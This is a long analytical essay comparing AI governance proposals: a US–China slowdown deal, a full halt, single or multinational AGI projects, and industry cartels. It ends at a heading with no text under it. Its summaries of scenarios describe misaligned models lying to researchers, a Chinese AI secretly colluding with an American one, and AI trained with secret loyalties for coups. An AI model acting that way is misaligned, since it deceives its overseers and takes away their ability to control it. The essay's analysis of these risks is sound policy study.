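Davidson proposes reversing the order. Countries would first stop building data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, there would be much less hardware available for a sudden advance in AI. If the parties later needed larger systems to make progress on safety, they could start building again. Switching in the other direction is much harder, because governments would have to demolish data centres they had spent years building. He argues that while so much is uncertain, it makes sense to begin with the approach that is easier to abandon.

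Davidson acknowledges two serious drawbacks of software-first. The first is that developers with plenty of chips can build very large models that reason in readable text, which makes them easier to supervise, but a shortage of chips would put more pressure on developers to use "neuralese", in which a model does its intermediate reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. He thinks researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, but under software-first they would have less capable AI to help them. The second drawback is that software is easier to steal than a data centre, so progress would be more likely to leak to secret projects.

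Plan A favours AI progress that comes from more chips over progress from better algorithms, mainly because of the risk of secret projects. One of its writers explained the arithmetic in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. The scenario's secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those do AI research. The secret project therefore has about half a percent as much compute as open research does, and it needs more than a decade to reach superintelligence. If progress came mostly from algorithms, a small project that obtained them would not be nearly as far behind.

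The writers had also anticipated Davidson's objection, which he raised while commenting on a draft. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a supplement in which Thomas Larsen, who led the project, accepts that more data centres would speed up AI research if the deal failed and the machines survived. He concludes that building them is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable. Davidson thinks the destruction of compute probably won't be reliable, and if he is right, Larsen's own reasoning counts against the build-up. The two therefore disagree less than their preferences suggest. AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* names Davidson among the group's constructive critics.

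Others close to the project lean towards restricting chips. One contributor wrote in the same discussion that heavy limits on the compute supply might by themselves gain 15 to 30 years, while algorithms kept improving, but more slowly.

Davidson also worries about China, which today has far less compute than the United States and less ability to advance the best algorithms. Plan A would narrow the gap in both. If the deal then broke and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the race, given its strength in manufacturing. He thinks a decisive Chinese lead would probably end in rule by a single global dictator. He thinks this isn't enough to reject Plan A, because he expects it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

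An agreement may also be impossible unless it lets China catch up. Several people whom Mowshowitz quotes doubt that China would sign a deal that kept it permanently behind. If they are right, changing the plan to prevent China from catching up would ease Davidson's worry but make the plan less acceptable to Beijing.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China, because serious American rules would make a deal more likely. He also told 80,000 Hours that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which progress largely by following them. If so, slowing American companies could bring some of the benefit of a slowdown before either country makes its data centres vulnerable to the other.

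Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A overall. He thinks the world will have to slow AI down at some point, values having a concrete proposal for doing so, and says the safety benefits of building more compute might outweigh all the costs he lists. For now he leans towards starting with software.

### Who decides what to ban?

Plan A describes in detail how countries would watch one another and what they would destroy if the deal failed, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has almost nothing on how they would settle disagreements before that point. In an example the essay takes from the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. The technique would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety cases, which rely on studying a model before release. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine,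 and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

A treaty normally gives its members a better way to settle disputes. The essay's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from those raw power would dictate. Without such a procedure, every argument about a training technique could become a contest over who was more willing to wreck both economies, which the essay compares to holding a Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals. According to the essay, there is also no reason to expect wise decisions from bargaining weighted by power. A procedure may be hard to add, because China would not accept a rule that favoured the United States in a deadlock, the United States would not accept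 one that favoured China, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo replied that the writers had debated how much structure to include and thought they had made the right choice, but would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. Even without one, he argued, transparency and the threat of destruction, with governments handling disputes case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present.

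His reply is more convincing about whether to have a deal than about how long it would last. Governments already settle disputes by bargaining and threats, and better information should help them. But Plan A also gives each of them a new way to cripple the other's economy, so a badly handled dispute could do much more damage than it does today. A procedure for handling disputes can be useful even if it doesn't decide every case. For example, it could freeze a disputed technique for 90 days while a joint panel examined it, giving leaders an alternative to escalation.

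Slow decisions could be as damaging as heated ones. A sceptical commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing an apparently minor improvement to its training data. Academics email the American AI safety agency to say that the new model seems subtly smarter. The agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of an environmental concern about a data centre. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later a test suggests that models may have become more inclined to deceive, and the president has to decide whether an ambiguous score is worth a confrontation. The commenter guesses that such a system could not slow progress by more than a factor of two, and that it would reward the countries most willing to get around the rules. He argues that governments can control physical things such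 as chip factories much more easily.

Verification could also do lasting harm to privacy. To confirm that a data centre is serving customers and not training a new model, inspectors need access to what its chips are doing, and under Plan A nearly all business, engineering and politics would involve AI. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's guarantee that providers store no data would cover chips equal to only 100,000 H100s worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance is likely to be worse in a race. He accepted that governments could begin with Plan A and drift into a more authoritarian version. Another commenter thinks this drift is inevitable, because those who carry out any such plan have an interest in keeping the power.

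### A complete halt

If a slowdown is dangerous because chips accumulate and hard decisions keep coming, countries could stop altogether. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for this purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which several governments now plan to start paying special attention. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring.

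A cap on computation becomes less effective each year if researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the agreement harder to verify. This ban relies on national laws and several kinds of verification, including protection for whistleblowers. The draft would also require anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. MIRI's team believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it at the time, but warned that further AI progress could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

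A halt avoids the handover to AI researchers and most of the arguments about new techniques. The AI Futures Project describes a version of it, "Plan S", with some sympathy in *AI 2040*. But its members fear that even a well-run halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). They point to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after thirty years. If the race has to resume, they would rather it did so under good conditions than during a crisis.

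The dry tinder argument also applies to a halt. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that chip production and research could continue under *AI 2040*'s version of a shutdown. After several decades of faster and cheaper chips, the eventual explosion could be so rapid that the halt would have done more harm than good. The commenter would ban research into more efficient chips and reduce the number of chip factories.

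The sceptic who worried about the 200-person agency goes further and proposes dismantling the supply chain, including the chip factories and the rare machines they use. He estimates that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train leading AI systems again, which would give countries time to negotiate a new agreement if the old one failed. One of the scenario's writers answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make secret projects more important. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up its chips than in one with hundreds of millions. The sceptic replied that countries serious enough to destroy their own factories would be unlikely to cheat, and that he would expect spies to discover a secret project more than 70% of the time.

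Bans on research also have drawbacks. If scientists can't publish what they learn about dangerous systems, the public and independent experts will find it harder to judge whether the halt is still necessary. One commenter suggested that American and Chinese officials oversee each other's laboratories and keep the findings secret from everyone else. Another pointed out that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each would have to trust the other not to use it.

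### Would joint research reach the right answer?

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work even if the deal held. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people working with AI systems on alignment are "likely to converge on wrong answers". He thinks the right conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who had come so far would be unlikely to accept it. On this view, the whole world might cooperate well for ten years and still agree on a wrong answer about alignment.

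The fear that an agreement will collapse and the fear that AI systems will give wrong answers about alignment favour different policies. If agreements are fragile and AI systems can do useful alignment research, countries should build capable systems and put them to work on alignment before the deal fails. If agreements can last and those systems would mislead their supervisors or share their blind spots, countries should stop first and look for another route. Plan A similarly recommends a halt to anyone who thinks the deal would be stable and that more capable AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous.

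Plan A's chance of success also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, nobody needs such a drastic plan, and if it is very hard, the deal may collapse before anyone solves it. One of the writers addressed the harder cases in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. He said the world would have to pause at a lower level of capability if developers can't keep expert-level systems under control, and pause for longer if the research takes more than a couple of years. These adjustments are sensible when people know they have a problem, but they don't address Soares's worry that people will mistakenly believe they have found the solution. On a related problem, another of the writers agreed that it may be very hard to make AI systems competent at philosophical questions, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

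Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt. The writers think the best kind of halt is one that countries intend to end after several years of planning a safe way forward. Both would therefore accept an agreement that could change direction.

However, changing direction gets harder as Plan A continues. If leaders became convinced in 2036 that modern methods could not work, they would have to start a halt in a world with more than a hundred times the computing power of 2030, a large body of published algorithms, and economies in which AI did nearly all the work. They could destroy the chips at enormous cost, but researchers around the world would still know the algorithms.

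## Could a joint project put lasting power in a few hands?

Plan A would spread advanced AI across many companies and countries so that none of them could dominate the rest. A joint project would instead merge the competitors, and its supporters hope it could then develop AI slowly and carefully. But whoever directed the project would control the only system of its kind, and could use that system to take power and keep it.

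### From a merger to lasting rule

If governments close or absorb every other advanced AI project, the remaining one has no competitor, and everyone else can use its systems only on its terms. *AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative. Such a project might give power back, for instance by handing its models to political leaders, but the choice would be its own.

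Coups have usually required many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their systems internally, describes how a small group could carry one out using highly advanced AI. In its example, an executive and a few trusted researchers at an AI company have unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Insiders could train secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies later come to depend on. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's computers. In each case, the plotters depend on far fewer people who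 could refuse to take part.

AI could also help them stay in power. No dictator can be sure that his human supporters will remain loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily if its supporters were AI systems. AI can also watch people through cameras, and researchers are testing it as a lie detector. The same surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup, so its effect depends on who controls it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could preserve a set of values by storing exact copies and correcting errors. Institutions run by such systems could pursue those values for millions of years if nothing outside disrupted them.

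In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes had been unstable partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and partly because people could compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no such countries to compare with. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that one would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

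In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world with one supreme decision-maker that can prevent any challenge to its position. He explains that a democratic world government could be one, and so could a dictatorship. A joint project that could enforce a worldwide ban on competitors would come close to being a singleton, even if honest people ran it. Its safety would depend on who ran it and whether anyone could replace them.

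The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI can replace nearly everyone whose consent a ruler needs. If AI could do office work but not patrol a city, soldiers could still refuse orders. Developers could also train AI systems to reject illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. But whoever controlled training could later remove this safeguard, and with only one project, nobody else would have a comparable system that still had it.

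### One Western project or several?

A few months before *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and Hadshar compared a single project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The analysis, which Forethought calls a rough research note, considers how merging Western projects into one that works closely with the US government would affect racing, security and the distribution of power. China would remain outside as a competitor.

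Merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain companies without a merger. Competition can also make developers safer, because they examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to win customers who want safer products.

The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining American computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The merged American project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

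A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew very large, it would have more staff and buildings for an attacker to exploit. Forethought thinks a merger would probably protect AI models better from weaker groups than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

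Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single competitor has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the public would have weaker AI than the people running the project. It would also have closer ties to the government, because the president would no longer divide his attention among several companies. All of this would make a coup easier, especially one that used secret loyalties, because fewer people outside the project would be able to detect them.

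A well-designed project could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and by restricting its own lobbying and media investments. But Forethought considers these safeguards less robust than competition. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly does so only while its rules require it, and those rules can change.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because of the concentration of power, though it stresses that it is very uncertain. It thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It lists several ways it could be wrong:

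- Only a single project might be able to keep its models secure.
- Regulation might fail to restrain separate companies.
- China might not speed up as much as the United States.
- Someone might design a single project that manages the risk of a coup.
- A good version of a single project might be easier to achieve than a good version of several.
- The risk of an AI takeover, or of dangerous technology spreading, might outweigh the risk from concentrated power.
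- A merger might be unavoidable.

Forethought argues that rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, because two companies can both cover their costs if total revenue is more than double what one of them spends. A leader that pulled far ahead could still effectively end the competition. Forethought suggests that governments could prevent this by making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

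The most serious gap in Forethought's analysis is its treatment of the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people's estimates, and acknowledged that it had not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the concentration of power. Critics replied that the conclusion depends on this estimate, because who controls an AI system matters only if people can control it.

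Whether one project is safer than several can depend on the risk of an AI takeover, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that if AI does not take over, the chance of tyranny is 5% with several projects and 20% with one, but that having a single project cuts the takeover risk by a third. If the takeover risk with several projects is 10%, the chance of avoiding both takeover and tyranny is about 86% with several projects and 75% with one. If the takeover risk with several projects is 50%, the chance is about 48% with several and 53% with one.

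Another critic argued that each additional project is another chance to build a disastrous system. The risks of AI takeover and human tyranny may also increase each other. Someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the system with enormous power and could not easily ask other people to check it. If the system were secretly misaligned, the coup would give it an opportunity to take over.

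### A committee in charge of superintelligence

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 describes a merger in which people keep control of AI. In October 2027, it splits from the race ending when OpenBrain's committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut off Agent-4's copies from their shared memory, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read.

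The delay erases OpenBrain's lead over China. To recover it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. The companies' leaders cooperate because they get positions in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Diplomats also discuss merging American and Chinese research into one international project, but neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other to comply.

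An Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 people now directs the world's most powerful AI. About half are technology executives, and the rest are government officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's goals and rules. Members can also read one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against the others. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but those who might try fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Secret loyalties are also hard to hide in a system whose reasoning people can read.

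By April 2028 the project has a superintelligence, Safer-4, which appears to be aligned. In July its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. As in Veld's story, the two systems agree to divide space, though this time the aligned one gets most of it. Again, only the White House learns about the division, and both countries install Consensus-1, which enforces it behind a public peace treaty.

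Americans elect a new president that autumn. The committee could decide the result, but enough members vote to give both candidates equal help from the AI, partly out of principle and partly because a whistleblower might otherwise expose them. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice president, who is running, mentions a group of experts without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to take charge. The vice president says Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily. Voters don't know that the superhuman model released to them in May has instructions to make them feel better about AI.

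Life then improves enormously for most people, and poverty disappears. As in Veld's story, China's government falls and countries join an American-led world government, here called the United Nations. But even the richest people remain below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

A few people in this story hold power that nobody else can take from them, though nobody suffers the horrors that the word "tyranny" suggests. A footnote compares the committee to the "Conditioners" imagined by C. S. Lewis, a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases. The outcome is good because the committee's members distrust one another, a few of them have principles, and the AI's reasoning stayed readable long enough. Close allies on the committee would have had the same powers and much less reason to check one another. Kokotajlo and his co-writers say in an appendix title that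 the ending "is not a recommendation".

### Who could command the system, and who could stop it?

The committee in AI 2027 improvises its rules in a few weeks. Several people have proposed designs in advance, and they differ most in how they separate the power to command the AI from the power to stop it.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a secure organisation that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, as its model. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more companies with shareholders all over the world. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized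 AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run a single project, but proposes safeguards in case it does.

| Design | Who commands the system | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified beyond the organisation itself | The organisation, if it cannot prove that its systems are safe |
| Intelsat-style project | The United States on most questions; a wider majority on major ones | The leaders of any founding member, using kill switches |
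| Open Global Investment | Company managers and directors | The government that sets the rules |
| Centralised US project | Project leaders and the government | Technical staff, the president or an expert board |

MAGIC comes closest to the kind of monopoly that worries Forethought. Member states would outlaw training runs outside the project above a limit, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Its researchers would work in separate groups under strict background checks, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. These rules make theft harder, but they also make it harder for staff to warn the public about an abuse of power. *Taking control* (2023), a second proposal for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight", but Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule or chain of command that would provide it. They mention a possible alternative with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each setting its own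 scientific direction. More people could then recognise a dangerous or dishonest plan, but security would be somewhat weaker.

The Intelsat-style plan is much more specific and names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to support a major decision, and the others could decide nothing without the United States.

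The two-thirds vote may protect the other countries less than it appears to. Companies could buy from the 23% of shares set aside for later investors, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would hold about 68% of the vote, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The main legal check would then be the separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

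Because a government might ignore the legal checks, the plan adds physical ones. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and at least six would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would work best before the AI went into general use. After that, a government might hesitate to switch off a system that ran its hospitals and power grid, much as governments might hesitate to destroy their computers under Plan A. The American government could also try to disable the switches on its own soil.

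Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. Those checks protect members from one another but do much less to protect countries outside the coalition. Under the plan, countries that stay out of the race would get a share of the profits and equity, limited access to the AI, and a commitment not to use it against their sovereignty. The plan's author admits that the membership would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks this may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. The author tentatively prefers such a project to the other feasible options, but worries that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

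Bostrom's model relies on those companies. It would give people in many countries a financial stake in AI, strengthen corporate governance and reduce the risk that a government would seize the companies. He describes it as "basically the status quo" and offers it as an option to compare with others, without being highly confident in it. It needs no new world body and can include several competing companies. But shareholders' rights depend on courts that can enforce them. If a company's managers or its host government controlled a superintelligence, foreign investors might hold valuable shares but have no way to enforce their rights.

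Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal gives the most people the power to halt work. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate that person. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, and a supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each new stage of training or use. Congress would give the board its authority by law.

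These safeguards are mainly meant to prevent accidents and loss of control. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, while other officials decided what to use it for. A model that obeyed a president's illegal order could pass every technical test, and a halt to training would not take away a model the president already had. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends preparing for a coup by people inside the project, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but her proposal does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power.

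Another option is to divide the work, so that no organisation both builds the most powerful models and uses them. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the early, expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would have systems nearly as good as the project's and the skill to notice cheating. However, the central project would still hold the best model, and Forethought has not seen a convincing plan for stopping it from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough.

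### Would the parties share the power or keep it?

The critic who thought that Plan A would inevitably drift into authoritarian rule argued that any plan for dealing with the dangers of AI without concentrating power could be changed so that the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, with everything else left the same. In the critic's view, if companies and governments are willing and able to carry out the original plan, they would always do better by choosing the changed version.

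Governments could, for example, keep all of Plan A's inspections but drop its promise of some private AI use. The critic asked why a country such as China would insist on that promise. Several powers could negotiate a balance among themselves that left everyone else with no influence over the future. Voters might prevent this if they understood what was happening and chose their leaders accordingly, but the critic was very pessimistic about that and thought only a complete halt could avoid concentrating power.

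Kokotajlo replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power by default and that this will be very hard to resist, but thought Plan A resists it about as well as any available plan except perhaps a halt. Racing concentrates power too, and he thought it would leave fewer companies and countries with the best AI than Plan A would, and the public knowing less about how developers trained it. Another critic doubted that the smaller democracies would have much influence, because China would not let them outvote it.

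The neighbouring-plan argument shows that the parties would be tempted, but not that they would give in. The same argument applies to every constitution, since the people who write one could always try to keep power for themselves, yet some constitutions have lasted for centuries. Conspirators also have to agree on who gets what, and each has to worry that the others will exclude them. That fear restrains the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, and the Intelsat-style plan depends on the same fear.

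AI could weaken this restraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. A system like Consensus-1 could enforce an agreement between distrustful rivals to divide the world between them just as reliably as it could enforce a fair treaty.

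## When does an agreement become a cartel against everyone else?

Rivals can divide the benefits of AI among themselves without merging. Companies can agree on what to sell and to whom, and states can agree on which of them may build what. On paper, such a deal may look just like a safety agreement, because both limit what the members do. If five companies promise to hold back their best models for a year, they may be protecting the public from a dangerous system, protecting themselves from competition, or both.

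### Four questions about outsiders

Motives are hard to prove and usually mixed, so an agreement's effects on outsiders are a better guide to whether it is a cartel.

- Whom does it bind? Members of a safety agreement give up something they could otherwise have done. Members of a cartel mostly restrict what other people can buy or build.
- Who gains? A safety agreement makes outsiders safer, while a cartel's profits come at their expense. It helps to ask whether the members would still want the agreement if the danger turned out to be imaginary.
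- Who can enter? A newcomer that meets the safety conditions can join a safety agreement or compete with its members. A cartel has to keep newcomers out or buy them off.
- Who can appeal? Outsiders who think a safety agreement harms them can take their case to someone the members do not control.

An honest agreement can do badly on one of the four questions. For example, its members may make money from a justified delay, or they may have good reason to keep the group small because they share details of a biological weapon. An agreement that does badly on all four is a cartel.

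### Delays, access and licences

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow how fast they make models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

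Subscribers lose something when a better model arrives late, but if the model is dangerous, they may gain much more from the delay. The companies could show that they were acting for safety by naming the danger in advance, stopping their own use of the model, and resuming when it passes a stated test. The leading company has the most to gain from a delay that freezes everyone's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed slowing down.

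If newcomers can keep building, the agreement shuts nobody out, but a careless newcomer may produce the model that the members held back. In July, Fortune (2026) described a call by staff at AI companies for government-backed rules that would hold every developer to the same limits at the same time. Such rules would make a delay more effective, but they would take away outsiders' freedom to compete, so outsiders would need a stronger right of appeal.

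A delay looks much worse if it covers only sales to the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, companies that kept their best systems to themselves for a year could automate tasks about eight times as long as their customers could. They could use that advantage to take over their customers' businesses or to build the next system sooner.

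Some restrictions on access are easy to justify. For example, the details that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December about cryptographic weaknesses would have helped attackers. When a restricted system has many legitimate uses, members can reassure outsiders by letting them apply for access and having an independent body decide.

Licensing rules can keep competitors out by law. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI systems and should require companies to test for them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* later did. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied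 in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

But an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear. If each licence requires $50 million of testing, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on a licence, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Governments could reduce the problem by licensing only the most capable systems and paying for some of the tests. They would also need to keep established companies from writing the tests, because those companies could require methods that only they have.

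### Why cartels break down

Most cartels are unstable because each member can make more money by cheating. Economists study this with a repeated game. Suppose n equal companies share a profit of 1 in each period while they all keep the agreement. A company that cheats undercuts the others and takes the whole profit until they notice, k periods later. The agreement then collapses, and nobody makes a profit again. The discount factor, δ, is how much a company values next period's profit relative to this period's, between 0 and 1.

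- A company that keeps the agreement gets 1/n in every period, which is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) in total.
- A cheat gets 1 in each of k periods, which is worth (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).
- Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when 1/n ≥ 1 − δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the cartel can last.

| Number of companies | Members detect cheating after one period | Members detect cheating after four periods |
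|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Faster detection makes a cartel more stable because a cheater has less time to profit. Small groups are also more stable, since each member already has a large share and has less to gain by taking the rest.

In AI, the discount factor also depends on the chance that one company wins outright. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that a company gains a lead nobody can overcome, the others can't value next quarter's profit at more than 0.9 of this quarter's. Five companies could then sustain a cartel if they caught cheating within two quarters, because 0.9² is 0.81, but not if it took three, because 0.9³ is about 0.73.

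The same formula applies whether the members are fixing prices or holding back a dangerous model, so the tools that verify a safety agreement could also police a cartel. Amodei considers "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access to an AI company, the key to verifying a slowdown. If these evaluators shared what they saw with the other members, they could also reveal that a company was secretly preparing a better product. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Phoebus cartel of light-bulb makers checked its members' compliance by having a Swiss laboratory test samples of their bulbs. Members had agreed to limit bulbs to about 1,000 hours, and the cartel fined companies whose bulbs lasted too long.

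A government can also stabilise collusion by accident. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that prices most likely rose because the firms used the information to compete less fiercely.

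Verification is less useful to a cartel if inspectors check only safety measures and keep prices, customers and product plans confidential. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised its evaluators the right to publish what they find. Publication would help outsiders spot an agreement that no longer served safety, although the Danish case suggests that competitors would also read the findings.

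### From a costly cartel to a catastrophic one

The Phoebus cartel made people buy more light bulbs, and it collapsed around the start of the Second World War. A cartel becomes a catastrophe, meaning lasting rule by a few people, only if outsiders need it and cannot end it.

A cartel's members would first need to control a technology with no adequate substitute. A country whose hospitals, banks and army ran on three companies' AI systems could not simply stop buying from them. For now, customers have alternatives, because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If a cartel included only American companies, many customers would switch to Chinese models. Including the Chinese companies would remove that alternative, but a safety agreement needs them too, because otherwise a dangerous model could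 still come from China.

The members would also need influence over the government that is supposed to check them. They might get it by threatening to withdraw their services, as the three companies do in the "Silicon Blackmail" scenario. Or the government might come to rely on their systems for the analysis it uses to regulate them. Either could let them block rules that would make their customers less dependent on them. But any member might still break the agreement, a weakness that rule through a single joint project doesn't have.

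AI companies influence the American government but do not control it in this way. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms of September's White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) cited an anonymous official who said the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, had opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

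### What competition law allows

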